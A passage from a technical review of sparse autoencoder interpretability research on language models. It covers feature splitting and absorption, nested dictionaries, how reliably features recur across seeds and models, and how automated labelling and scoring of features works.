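Vocabulary size may explain part of the disagreement. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a dictionary of 768 features has one feature for every 65 tokens, and a dictionary of 24,576 has one for every two. As a dictionary grows, the feature for a very common token such as "the" may already be splitting by context while thousands of rarer tokens are getting their first dedicated feature. The number of single-token features could then rise even if Bricken's account is correct for common tokens. But vocabulary size doesn't explain why A/0 has single-token features with only 512 features, while the smallest GPT-2 dictionaries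 have few or none.

The layer being studied could explain that difference. The one-layer model's MLP comes after a single attention block, so the current token probably determines much of its activation. By layer 8, GPT-2's residual stream contains the output of eight attention and MLP blocks, and a small dictionary may use its features for broad properties of the text. This can't be true of all residual streams, since Logan Riggs Smith found mostly single-token features in the residual stream of Pythia-70M. A fair test would use the same detector on MLP and residual stream activations at several dictionary sizes.

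The detection method is the most likely explanation for the rise in the GPT-2 counts. Neither GPT-2 test checks whether a feature fails to fire on some occurrences of its token. A feature for "the" in mathematics can have "the" in all of its top 20 examples, and it may also fire when the model reads "the" alone. If one " P" feature splits into ten that each depend on context, both tests could count ten token-specific features instead of one. The rise may therefore result from the splitting that Bricken and colleagues describe. Measuring how many occurrences of its token each feature fires on, at every dictionary size, would show whether it does.

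### Holes in broad features

Splitting can also leave a broad feature in place but with exceptions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a form of this in which the exceptions are hard to spot. Their task, identifying the first letter of the current token, has known answers. Their main model was Gemma 2 2B, with GemmaScope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

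In one layer-3 dictionary, feature 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its activations that are correct) and recall (the share of S-words that it catches), is 0.81 out of 1. Yet it doesn't fire on " short", even though a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) detects the S and the model can spell the word. Feature 1085, a single-token feature for "short" and its variants, fires instead.

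Feature 1085 carries the missing information. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510, but it is about five times as active on " short" as 6510 is on other S-words. It therefore adds a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating it changed the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other feature. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from 1085 before ablating it, the effect disappeared. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature supplies some of the first-letter information that the general one would otherwise supply.

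The sparsity penalty favors absorption whenever one property always implies another. If "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one, each present with strength 1, then representing the word with two features gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single feature pointing along their sum gives the same reconstruction with an activation, and therefore a penalty, of √2, or about 1.41. Unlike the combined feature in the earlier example of "the" in mathematics, this one doesn't take up an extra place in the dictionary. "Short" never occurs without an initial S, so the dictionary doesn't need a separate feature for the rest of the word's meaning.

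Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a toy dataset containing four true features, one present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When all four occurred independently, a dictionary of four features recovered them perfectly. When one of the rare features could occur only alongside the common one, its dictionary feature pointed along the sum of the two, and the dictionary feature for the common one stopped firing whenever the rare one was present. The dictionary features for the other two were unaffected.

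To measure absorption in real dictionaries, the team first finds the feature or features that best identify each letter. It then selects the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features activate. A token counts as a case of absorption if one other feature clearly has the largest ablation effect and its direction aligns at least slightly with the probe's. A letter's absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the probe correctly assigns to that letter.

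Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including L1 and TopK dictionaries for other models, and was more common in larger and sparser ones. The measure probably underestimates the rate, since it misses cases in which several features together cause the absorption or the main feature fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point attention has moved the letter information to a later token.

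Ordinary splitting is less of a problem. One dictionary has separate features for lowercase and uppercase L, and a classifier using both is noticeably better than one using either alone. Anyone looking for an L feature would easily find both. But the gap at " short" is hard to notice in a list of the feature's strongest examples.

### Moving features between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger dictionary contains only finer versions of the features in a smaller one. They used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. In a method called stitching, they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If adding a feature lowers the error, it contributes information the smaller dictionary lacked. The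 error rises when the smaller dictionary already represented the same information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice.

Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted the larger dictionary's features by decoder direction. They classed a feature as novel if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Adding novel features to the smaller dictionary usually lowered the error. They classed the rest as reconstruction features and used them to replace the most similar features in the smaller dictionary.

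Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smallest dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature is active, squared error rises by 0.29 in the larger dictionary (from 2.23 to 2.52) and by 0.59 in the smaller one (from 2.70 to 3.29). An n-gram feature can therefore appear as a dictionary grows without having split from a broader feature.

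Other features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues interpret these as combinations, such as a single feature for "blue square" instead of separate features for "blue" and "square".

To look for such combinations, they trained a second dictionary on the decoder directions of the one with 49,152 features. This meta-dictionary has 2,304 features and uses about four to reconstruct each direction. It breaks a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that include science, famous people, German and words that start with a capital E. The parts of a feature for rugby include sports, Ireland and words that start with R. The first-letter parts are consistent with the results on absorption, in which features for particular words also carried spelling information.

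The parts are reasonably easy to recognise. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resemble features in an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 features, so large-dictionary features seem to be built partly from small-dictionary ones. But the meta-dictionary explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% could be information specific to each combination, as Bricken and colleagues would expect for "the" in physics, or just the error of a small dictionary. The meta-dictionary is also a sparse autoencoder whose training rewards short descriptions, so its parts aren't necessarily the ones the language model uses.

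### Nested dictionaries and the idea of one correct list

A change to the training loss can remove some of the incentive for absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest several dictionary sizes inside one dictionary, like Russian dolls. The main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in M}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2,$$

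where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone and $M$ is the list of sizes. The first features have to work without the later ones, which pushes them towards broad properties.

In the " short" example, suppose the first feature is for "starts with S" and the second is for "short", with nested sizes of one and two. If the first feature fires on " short", the one-feature reconstruction misses only the perpendicular "short" part, and the squared error is 1. If the second feature has absorbed the letter and the first doesn't fire, the one-feature reconstruction misses everything, and the error is 2. Both arrangements reconstruct " short" perfectly with two features, so a loss on the full reconstruction alone is the same for both. Absorption adds 1 to the nested loss but reduces the L1 penalty by only $0.59\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight and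 is usually small.

Bussmann and colleagues found absorption in ordinary dictionaries for a four-layer model trained on children's stories. With 300 features, one feature fires on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 features, its counterpart no longer fires on "Lily", which now has its own feature. On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features per token, nested dictionaries had less absorption and less overlap between decoder directions than ordinary ones, but slightly worse reconstruction. They also report that nested dictionaries often improve or hold steady on practical tasks as they grow, while other types get worse.

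Nested dictionaries can also have many features for specific phrases. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests on Qwen 3 4B, about eight times as many bigrams had a matching feature with nested training as without it. The effect on single-token features is unclear, because the nested dictionary that Cho and colleagues tested scored 0.99%, right at their detector's limit.

Nested training doesn't completely remove these problems, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which proposes another method for reducing redundancy. Research on fixes also relies heavily on Chanin's first-letter task. *Tree SAE* (2026), which organises features into a hierarchy, uses it to measure both splitting and absorption. The task is convenient because the right answer is always known, but a method that works for first letters may not work for topics or grammar. *Tree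 SAE* also measures how often features combine, using the average similarity between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour. Real relationships between features, such as those between weekdays, can also raise that average.

These results make it unlikely that ordinary training leads to one correct list of features. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set and that smaller ones summarise it more coarsely, so choosing exactly the right size matters less. The base64 family fits this picture well, but absorption does not, because the broad features in a larger dictionary can be less reliable than those in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues also acknowledged that some features may belong to continuous families, which a dictionary could keep splitting indefinitely, so there would be no correct number of features.

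Leask and colleagues say a correct list of features should be unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. None of their dictionaries appears to be complete. The squared error falls from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304, and the last doubling still reduces it by about 6%. Their larger dictionaries also contain features that break down into simpler ones. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, so they leave open whether a correct list exists. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Nested dictionaries make that choice matter less because they provide broad and narrow features together. But researchers still choose the nested sizes, or the distribution they are drawn from, and a different choice could change which features count as broad.

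## Dictionaries trained from different seeds and on different models

A dictionary's features depend on the size the researcher chooses and on the random seed, which sets the weights at the start of training. If a feature appears with one seed but not with others, it's a poor unit for describing the language model. Comparing dictionaries for two language models is a harder test, because the activations differ too. Both comparisons need a rule for deciding when two features are the same.

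### Rules for matching features

Features have no natural order, so feature 500 in one dictionary need not correspond to feature 500 in another. Researchers match features across dictionaries by comparing their activations or their directions.

To compare features by their activations, researchers run the same text through both models and calculate the Pearson correlation between two features' activations over all the tokens. This works even if the models have activation vectors of different lengths, but both models must split text into the same tokens. The correlation is unreliable for rare features, since a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 fires only about ten times in a million tokens. Two features can also fire on the same passages but correlate only modestly because their activations peak on different words.

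The cosine similarity of two decoder directions doesn't depend on a sample of text, but it makes sense only for dictionaries of the same activations, because nothing aligns the axes of separately trained models. The usual threshold for counting two features as the same is 0.7. Two random directions in 768 dimensions almost never come close to that, but it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Suppose that features for "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics each put a weight of 0.85 on a common "the" direction, and the rest on perpendicular subject directions. Their similarity is 0.85², or about 0.72, so they would count as the same feature. Comparing decoder directions also ignores the encoder, which determines when a feature fires.

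The simplest way to form pairs is to match each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, which lets several features share one counterpart. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose dictionary A has two features for " P" in different contexts, while dictionary B has one feature for " P" and one for commas. A's features have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to B's " P" feature, and both have a similarity of 0.1 to the comma feature. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both with " P", which hides the fact that one feature in B is split into two in A. The Hungarian algorithm pairs the first with " P" and the second with the comma feature, because 0.9 + 0.1 is more than 0.8 + 0.1. The second feature then seems to have no counterpart, even though it is similar to B's " P" feature.

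This choice matters little in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules on their GPT-2 dictionaries, and the two sets of matched features had an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

### How much two runs have in common

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They matched the features with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this strict test, the dictionaries shared 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B.

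As more dictionaries were trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, the share of features unique to one dictionary fell slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve levels off above zero, which suggests that some features would remain unique to one run however many runs were added.

The method of enforcing sparsity also affects the overlap. TopK dictionaries shared fewer features across seeds than ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared between seeds, but they used ReLU and smaller dictionaries.

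Features without a counterpart can still have a clear meaning. One of Paulo and Belrose's examples responds to definite articles and similar words in formal legal language, such as licensing terms. Its assigned match in the other run responds to punctuation and short connecting words, and the two have a similarity of only 0.27. The example is a token-in-context feature, the type that gives the most reason to suspect that the dictionary has joined two things the model stores separately. However, Paulo and Belrose chose their examples partly for their good explanations, so this one doesn't show how often token-in-context features fail to recur.

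Every GemmaScope dictionary started from the same seed, according to Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Features in neighbouring layers may therefore match partly because their dictionaries began with the same weights. This complicates the earlier finding by Cho and colleagues that fewer than 5% of features in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B lack a counterpart in the next layer.

### Reappearance in 96 dictionaries

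Comparing two runs can show how many features recur, but not how reliably each one does. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries, enough to estimate this reliability for each feature. The dictionaries differ only in their starting weights. Each is a TopK dictionary with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 with the same billion tokens in the same order.

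A feature's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 dictionaries in which it has a match at the 0.7 threshold. With cut-offs of 5% and 95%, an unstable feature reappears in at most 4 of those dictionaries and a stable one in at least 91.

It takes many runs to distinguish reliable features from fairly reliable ones. A feature with a 90% chance of reappearing in any given run has a 43% chance of appearing in all of eight other runs. With 95 other runs, it has only about a 3% chance of passing as stable.

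The mean reappearance rate is about 0.75, so on average about 75% of the features in one run also appear in another. This is much higher than the 42% for Pythia-160M, but the two results come from different language models, sites and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov's test ignores the encoder. About 52% of the features are stable and 10% are unstable, so the remaining 38% must reappear in roughly 60% of runs on average to give that mean. In a separate comparison from the same study, with the same layer and dictionary size, 45% were stable and 8% were unstable, so differences of a few points between settings mean little.

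In GPT-2 dictionaries of this size, the unstable share falls from 22% in layer 4 to 3% in layer 10. For Gemma 2 2B, it falls from 4% in layer 7 to 0.5% in layer 18. The pattern is less regular for Pythia-160M, where the unstable share reaches 47% in one of the larger dictionaries.

The results for different sparsity methods at layer 7 of GPT-2 support Paulo and Belrose's finding about TopK:

| Method | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
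|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK is almost identical to TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. At similar sparsity, the L1 dictionaries are more stable but reconstruct less well. Worse reconstruction can't fully explain their greater stability, because a less sparse L1 dictionary, with 91 active features, reconstructs about as well as a TopK dictionary with 32 and has about a ninth as many unstable features.

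High stability shows that a feature didn't arise by chance from the dictionary's starting weights, but not that the language model uses it. A loss that favours a combined feature can favour it from every seed, and the L1 penalty, which clearly rewards combinations, also gives the most stable dictionaries. But the method doesn't produce stable features from all activations, since the share of stable features falls sharply in dictionaries trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2.

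### What stable and unstable features respond to

Token entropy measures how widely a feature's activations are spread over the vocabulary. If $\pi(v)$ is the share of a feature's active positions that fall on token $v$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v).$$

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally often on 20 tokens has an entropy of ln 20, or about 3.0. The measure counts every active position equally, regardless of activation strength, so a feature that fires strongly on only one token can still have a high entropy if it has many weak activations on other tokens.

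Stable and unstable features both fall into two main groups, one with low entropy and one with higher entropy, so the number of tokens a feature responds to doesn't determine its stability. Unstable features tend to respond to punctuation, formatting and short word fragments, while stable ones range from single words and close synonyms to broader ideas that many words can express.

Automatic explanations, written by a language model that reads examples of each feature's activations, show the same difference. Typical explanations of unstable features mention words that start with "Tro" or contain "wr". Those of stable features mention the phrase "no longer", or reflexive pronouns. Gerasimov and colleagues counted keywords in the explanations that predicted activations reasonably well:

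| Keyword | Reappears in under 5% of runs | 5% to 10% | 90% to 95% | 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |

Most of the change occurs among the features that reappear in the fewest runs. Features that reappear in only 5% to 10% of runs already have far fewer explanations containing "starting" and far more containing "phrase". In a test on 100 features, half stable and half unstable, GPT-5 told the two types apart with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

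The table's percentages are shares of 1,020 unstable features in the first column and 6,547 stable features in the last, so "substring" appears in the explanations of about 400 unstable features and about 740 stable ones. Most of the fragment detectors in these two groups are therefore stable, even though an unstable feature is more likely to detect a fragment.

### Removing unstable features

To test how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set the activations of randomly chosen features of each type to zero. They then measured the explained variance of the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token loss when it ran on that reconstruction. Unstable features fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable features, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Even so, removing the unstable features barely changed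 the explained variance and raised the loss only modestly, while removing the stable features did much more damage.

The four-to-one ratio more than makes up for the difference in frequency, since it removes about 1.6 times as many activations. It may not fully make up for the difference in strength, because stable features are more often very strong and squared error grows with the square of the missing activation. The test shows that a typical unstable feature contributes little, but not that it would contribute less than a stable feature of equal strength.

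The researchers also built new dictionaries from features pooled across runs. A dictionary built from the 16,384 most reproducible features and trained briefly reconstructed nearly as well as an ordinary one. A dictionary built from the least reproducible features did worse than one trained from random weights for the same time. However, the brief training also made some of the reproducible features less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

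### Unstable features in a recurring subspace

Unstable features rarely reappear individually, but as a group they occupy similar parts of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features by their decoder directions in one dictionary, and it worked about as well on dictionaries from other seeds. Its F1 score was between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the cut-off for unstable features, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every feature unstable.

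The principal directions of one run's unstable features also capture nearly as much of the variance among another run's unstable features as that run's own principal directions do. The effective rank of the unstable features, which estimates how many dimensions they spread over, is between about 450 and 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally many stable features.

One explanation is that some activations lie in a region that many different sets of directions can describe about equally well, so the seed determines which set the dictionary learns. To test whether this could happen, the researchers built artificial activations by adding together eight directions at a time from a set of 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the directions could point anywhere, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the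 first 80 almost perfectly, but the features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

Rotation within the plane can't fully explain this result. In a plane, a feature fails the 0.7 test only if the other dictionary has a gap of about 90 degrees around that feature's direction, and 20 features spread over the plane would leave no such gap. Many of the learned features probably point partly outside the plane, mixing its contents with other directions. The artificial data shows that crowding can cause instability, but the mechanism may be more complicated than a choice between equivalent axes.

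### Whether rarity is enough to explain instability

The difference in firing frequency suggests a simpler explanation, that rare patterns appear too seldom in the training data for the dictionary to learn them consistently. Paulo and Belrose's results partly support this. In Pythia-160M, the features that fire most often recur in all the other runs, and those that fire least often recur in none. But many unshared features fire more often than shared ones, and apart from these extremes, better-matched features tend to fire less often.

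The unstable features in GPT-2 are also hard to explain by a shortage of examples. A feature that fires on 0.18% of tokens fires about 1.8 million times during training on a billion tokens. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. In the artificial data, the 20 directions in the plane were unstable although nothing in the design made them rarer than the others. L1 dictionaries trained on the same model, where the same fragments are just as rare, have almost no unstable features.

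Rarity could still explain part of the difference in content. Words that start with "Tro" are less common than reflexive pronouns, so a group of rarer features will tend to include more fragment detectors whether or not fragments are harder to learn. The keyword counts don't adjust for frequency. Comparing the explanations of stable and unstable features that fire equally often would separate the two effects.

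### Penalising large weights

Another way to reduce the influence of the seed is to limit the number of equally good solutions that training can reach. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on the squared size of the weights and tested it on TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with three seeds. Since the decoder directions had a fixed length of one, the penalty could shrink only the encoder.

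Under Paulo and Belrose's strict test, the shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35%. But this is a fraction of the features still in use, and the penalty had eliminated most of the dictionary, leaving only 1,699 features at 40 active features per token. The number of shared features rose much less, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Because that number also rose, the higher fraction isn't just the result of discarding features that didn't match.

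Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty helps mainly by bringing the dictionary to a more suitable size. They didn't train an unpenalised dictionary of about 1,700 features, which would have tested this directly. Their measure also uses the absolute value of the cosine, so two features that point in opposite directions can count as a match, although they have opposite effects on the reconstruction. The starting figure of under 2% is unusually low compared with the other results, so the same penalty might help much less in a dictionary that is already fairly stable.

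### Two one-layer models

Changing the language model's own seed tests whether a feature depends on that particular model. Anthropic's team trained a second one-layer transformer with the same architecture and data as its first but a different seed, then trained a dictionary, B/1, on the second model's activations. For each feature in A/1, the first model's dictionary, they found the feature in B/1 with the most similar activations. The median correlation was 0.72, higher than the 0.46 they got when they compared the models' neurons in the same way.

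Features that fire on the same tokens don't always have similar logit weights. The two Arabic features' activations correlate at 0.91, but their logit weights correlate at only 0.23. The most extreme case is the feature for "pone" in PLOS One citations, A/1/3949, and its counterpart, B/1/3321. Their activations correlate at 0.98, but their logit weights correlate negatively.

Yet both features usefully predict the full stop after "@pone" in "@pone.0082392", the only token with a high weight in both. The correlation counts every token in the vocabulary equally, so thousands of small, essentially random weights affect it more than this shared one does. The small weights have little effect on the model's output because other parts of the model have already made their tokens very unlikely.

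To get a better measure, the team multiplied each activation by the feature's logit weight for the token that came next. They then correlated these scores across positions in a sample of text to see whether two features help with the same predictions. The results agreed closely with the activation correlations, so in a one-layer model, features that fire together also tend to help with the same predictions.

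### A transformer and a model without attention

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which are less alike than the two one-layer models. Mamba has no attention and instead carries information forward in a running state, but both models use the same tokeniser and were trained on the Pile. The researchers trained a dictionary of 24,576 features after every layer, then searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activations correlated most strongly with those of each Pythia feature over a million tokens.

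They also made two comparisons to show how much similarity to expect:

| What changes | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the dictionary's seed | 0.81 |
| The language model's seed | 0.76 |
| The language model's architecture | 0.74 |

About three-quarters of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect score remains even when the language model stays the same. Changing the architecture lowers the average by only 0.02 more than changing the model's seed. The true difference may be slightly larger, because Mamba's 24 layers offer twice as many possible matches as Pythia's 12. Neurons showed almost no similarity between the two architectures.

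Matching features in Pythia and Mamba appear at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia usually has its best match around layer 8 of Mamba. Over 30% of Pythia's features have a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95.

Wang and colleagues read a number of matched pairs and found that correlations close to 1 belonged mostly to very simple features that fire on individual tokens, such as punctuation marks, digits and prefixes. Pairs with broader themes mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8. GPT-4o's ratings of each feature's complexity showed the same trend. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the models' features capture different themes, since two features can fire on the same passages but differ in strength from word to word.

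The high scores for single-token features are also weaker evidence about the models than they seem. Both models receive the same tokens, so two features that each recover the current token will correlate almost perfectly, even if the models use it in entirely different ways. Matches between broader features are more informative because each model has to infer the theme, although both could have learned it from the same regularities in the Pile.

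Simple features match best across models, even though unstable features also tend to be simple. This is partly because simple features for whole words can be stable, while the unstable ones are more often for word fragments. The dictionaries also differ, as Wang's use an L1 penalty, which gives far fewer unstable features than TopK in GPT-2.

### Relations between features

Two models could also organise their features in similar ways, for example with the months near one another and far from the emotions. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tested this on pairs of transformers with the same tokeniser. It paired features by activation correlation, then compared the layout of their decoder directions using SVCCA and RSA. SVCCA finds linear transformations that line up the two sets of directions and measures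 how well they match. RSA measures whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The RSA score was only 0.195, but still far above the random score of about 0.0004. The models' feature directions therefore line up well after a linear transformation, but the distances between features agree only loosely. Groups of related features also matched. In Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Features for countries passed the same test in the Pythia models but not in one pair of Gemma models.

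These scores apply to a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or line breaks, after noticing that such pairs greatly lowered the scores. They also required the features in each pair to share at least one of their top five tokens, and removed cases where several features had the same counterpart. Only 10% to 30% of pairs usually remained. Dropping punctuation excludes some of the simplest and most common features, while requiring a shared token favours features tied to particular words. The text samples were also small, at 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 22,500 for the Gemma models. A feature that fires on 0.18% of tokens would fire only about 40 to 55 times in samples of this size.

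### Models with different tokenisers

GPT-2 Small and Gemma split text into different tokens, so their features' activations can't be correlated token by token. Cho and colleagues instead compared the features' automatically generated explanations. They converted each explanation to a vector that represents its meaning and counted two features as a match if their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Of GPT-2 Small's 364 single-token features, 87 (24%) had a match in Gemma. The rate was highest for proper nouns, at 45 of 138 (33%), and lowest for function words, at 3 of 22 (14%).

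The true rate could be higher or lower. Explanations of GPT-2's single-token features contain the feature's top token only 64% of the time. If a match required both explanations to contain the token, and Gemma's did so equally often, even a perfect correspondence would produce a match rate of only about 41%. Some matches could also be false, because features for different but related words can have similar explanations, and the study gives no match rate for randomly chosen features. Comparing both models' activations on the same text, by whole word rather than by token, would test the correspondence without relying on explanations.

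## Ratings of features, and the untrained models that test them

Researchers chose most of the features in the case studies, and a feature can recur with every training seed yet still make no sense to a reader. To measure how interpretable a typical feature is, researchers rate randomly drawn features by hand or with a language model. These ratings are informative only if they fall when there is less to find, so several teams have also rated features from language models with random weights.

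### A blinded rating by hand

For their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues had one of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rate features from A/1 and individual neurons without knowing which was which. He formed an interpretation of each unit from the text that activates it and the next tokens it favours, then gave points for:

- his confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3);
- how well the strongly activating tokens fit it (0 to 5);
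- how well the favoured next tokens fit it (0 to 3), where a unit with some misfits could win back a point if their effects were clearly smaller;
- how specific the interpretation is (0 to 3).

The maximum score is 14, and the authors regard anything above 8 as quite interpretable. Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. An interval is one of 11 equal slices of the range between zero and the unit's highest activation. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, which means he couldn't form any hypothesis about the typical neuron.

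As in the DNA case study, sampling every activation level avoids overrating a unit based on its strongest examples. The features were less consistent with their interpretations at low activations, possibly because a feature's direction is slightly misaligned with the correct one, so the feature also responds weakly to something else.

A gap of 12 points is hard to attribute to chance, but it comes from one rater, who was also an author, and from about two and a half intervals per unit. The team also left out 460 of A/1's 4,096 features because they never fired or fired on fewer than one token in a million. Almost none of the very rare features in these dictionaries make sense, so a sample of the whole dictionary would probably have scored somewhat lower.

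### Letting a language model write and test the labels

Rating by hand is slow, so Bricken's team also gave the job to Anthropic's model Claude, using a method that OpenAI researchers had introduced for neurons. It is known as simulation scoring:

1. Claude reads 49 short examples with the feature's activations marked on a scale of 0 to 9, and writes a label. The examples cover the whole activation range. Five are random text, and ten show the feature's top tokens in other contexts.
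2. In a new conversation, Claude sees the label and 60 unmarked examples of nine tokens each, and predicts the activation on every token.
3. The score is the rank correlation between the 540 predictions and the true activations.

Twenty of the 60 test examples also show the top tokens out of context, which makes the test harder for token-in-context features. If a feature fires on "the" only in texts about machine learning, the label "the word *the*" will wrongly predict activity in all 20 of those examples. Claude predicted feature activations significantly better than neuron activations.

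The scores depend heavily on the mix of examples. When the team weighted the examples by how often they would occur in ordinary text, many features' scores fell close to zero. Nearly all the weight then went to random text, where a typical feature is inactive and even a few false positives lower the score sharply.

Later studies mostly use tests that are cheaper to run, in which a model answers yes or no. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses detection scoring. GPT-4o-mini writes a label from up to 15 of a feature's strongest examples. A separate copy then reads 100 texts, of which 50 activate the feature at various strengths and 50 don't, and uses the label to judge which ones activate it. The score is its accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson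 and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses a variant called fuzzing, in which tokens in each text are highlighted and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. A label for fuzzing therefore has to identify the tokens as well as the kind of text.

Bricken and colleagues also tested whether a label predicts a feature's effect on the output. They gave Claude the label and 100 tokens, and asked which tokens could plausibly come next. Half were random, and half ranked from about 10th to 60th among the tokens whose probability the feature raises most. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

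Claude had also seen the ten most favoured tokens when it wrote the label, so a label that describes those ten can do well on the next 50 even if it fits the activating text badly. The 74% therefore shows that a feature's favoured tokens have something in common, but it is weaker evidence that they go with the text that activates the feature.

### Why a single word makes an easy label

Suppose a feature fires on every occurrence of the word "papers" and on nothing else. The label "the word *papers*" predicts every activation, including those in the out-of-context examples, so the feature scores almost perfectly in simulation, detection and fuzzing. But someone could write that label without understanding what the model does with the word.

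Detection scoring can also give a wrong label a high score. Suppose the feature fires on "papers" only in academic prose. All 50 activating texts contain the word, and perhaps one of the 50 random texts does. The label "papers" is then right 99 times out of 100, although it omits the context. A high detection score therefore doesn't distinguish a single-token feature from a token-in-context feature, unless the word appears in most random texts. The higher detection scores that Gerasimov and colleagues report for stable features have the same limitation.

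### Whether a feature fires whenever it should

A label based on where a feature fires can't show where it should fire but doesn't. For example, a feature for words that start with S may fail to fire on " short". In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) look for such gaps without using labels. They give 15 excerpts in which a feature fires to GPT-4.1-mini, ask it for ten new texts of the same kind, and count how many activate the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the request made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

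They applied the test to a GemmaScope dictionary of about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. These failures didn't seem to be due to flaws in the new texts. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real examples.

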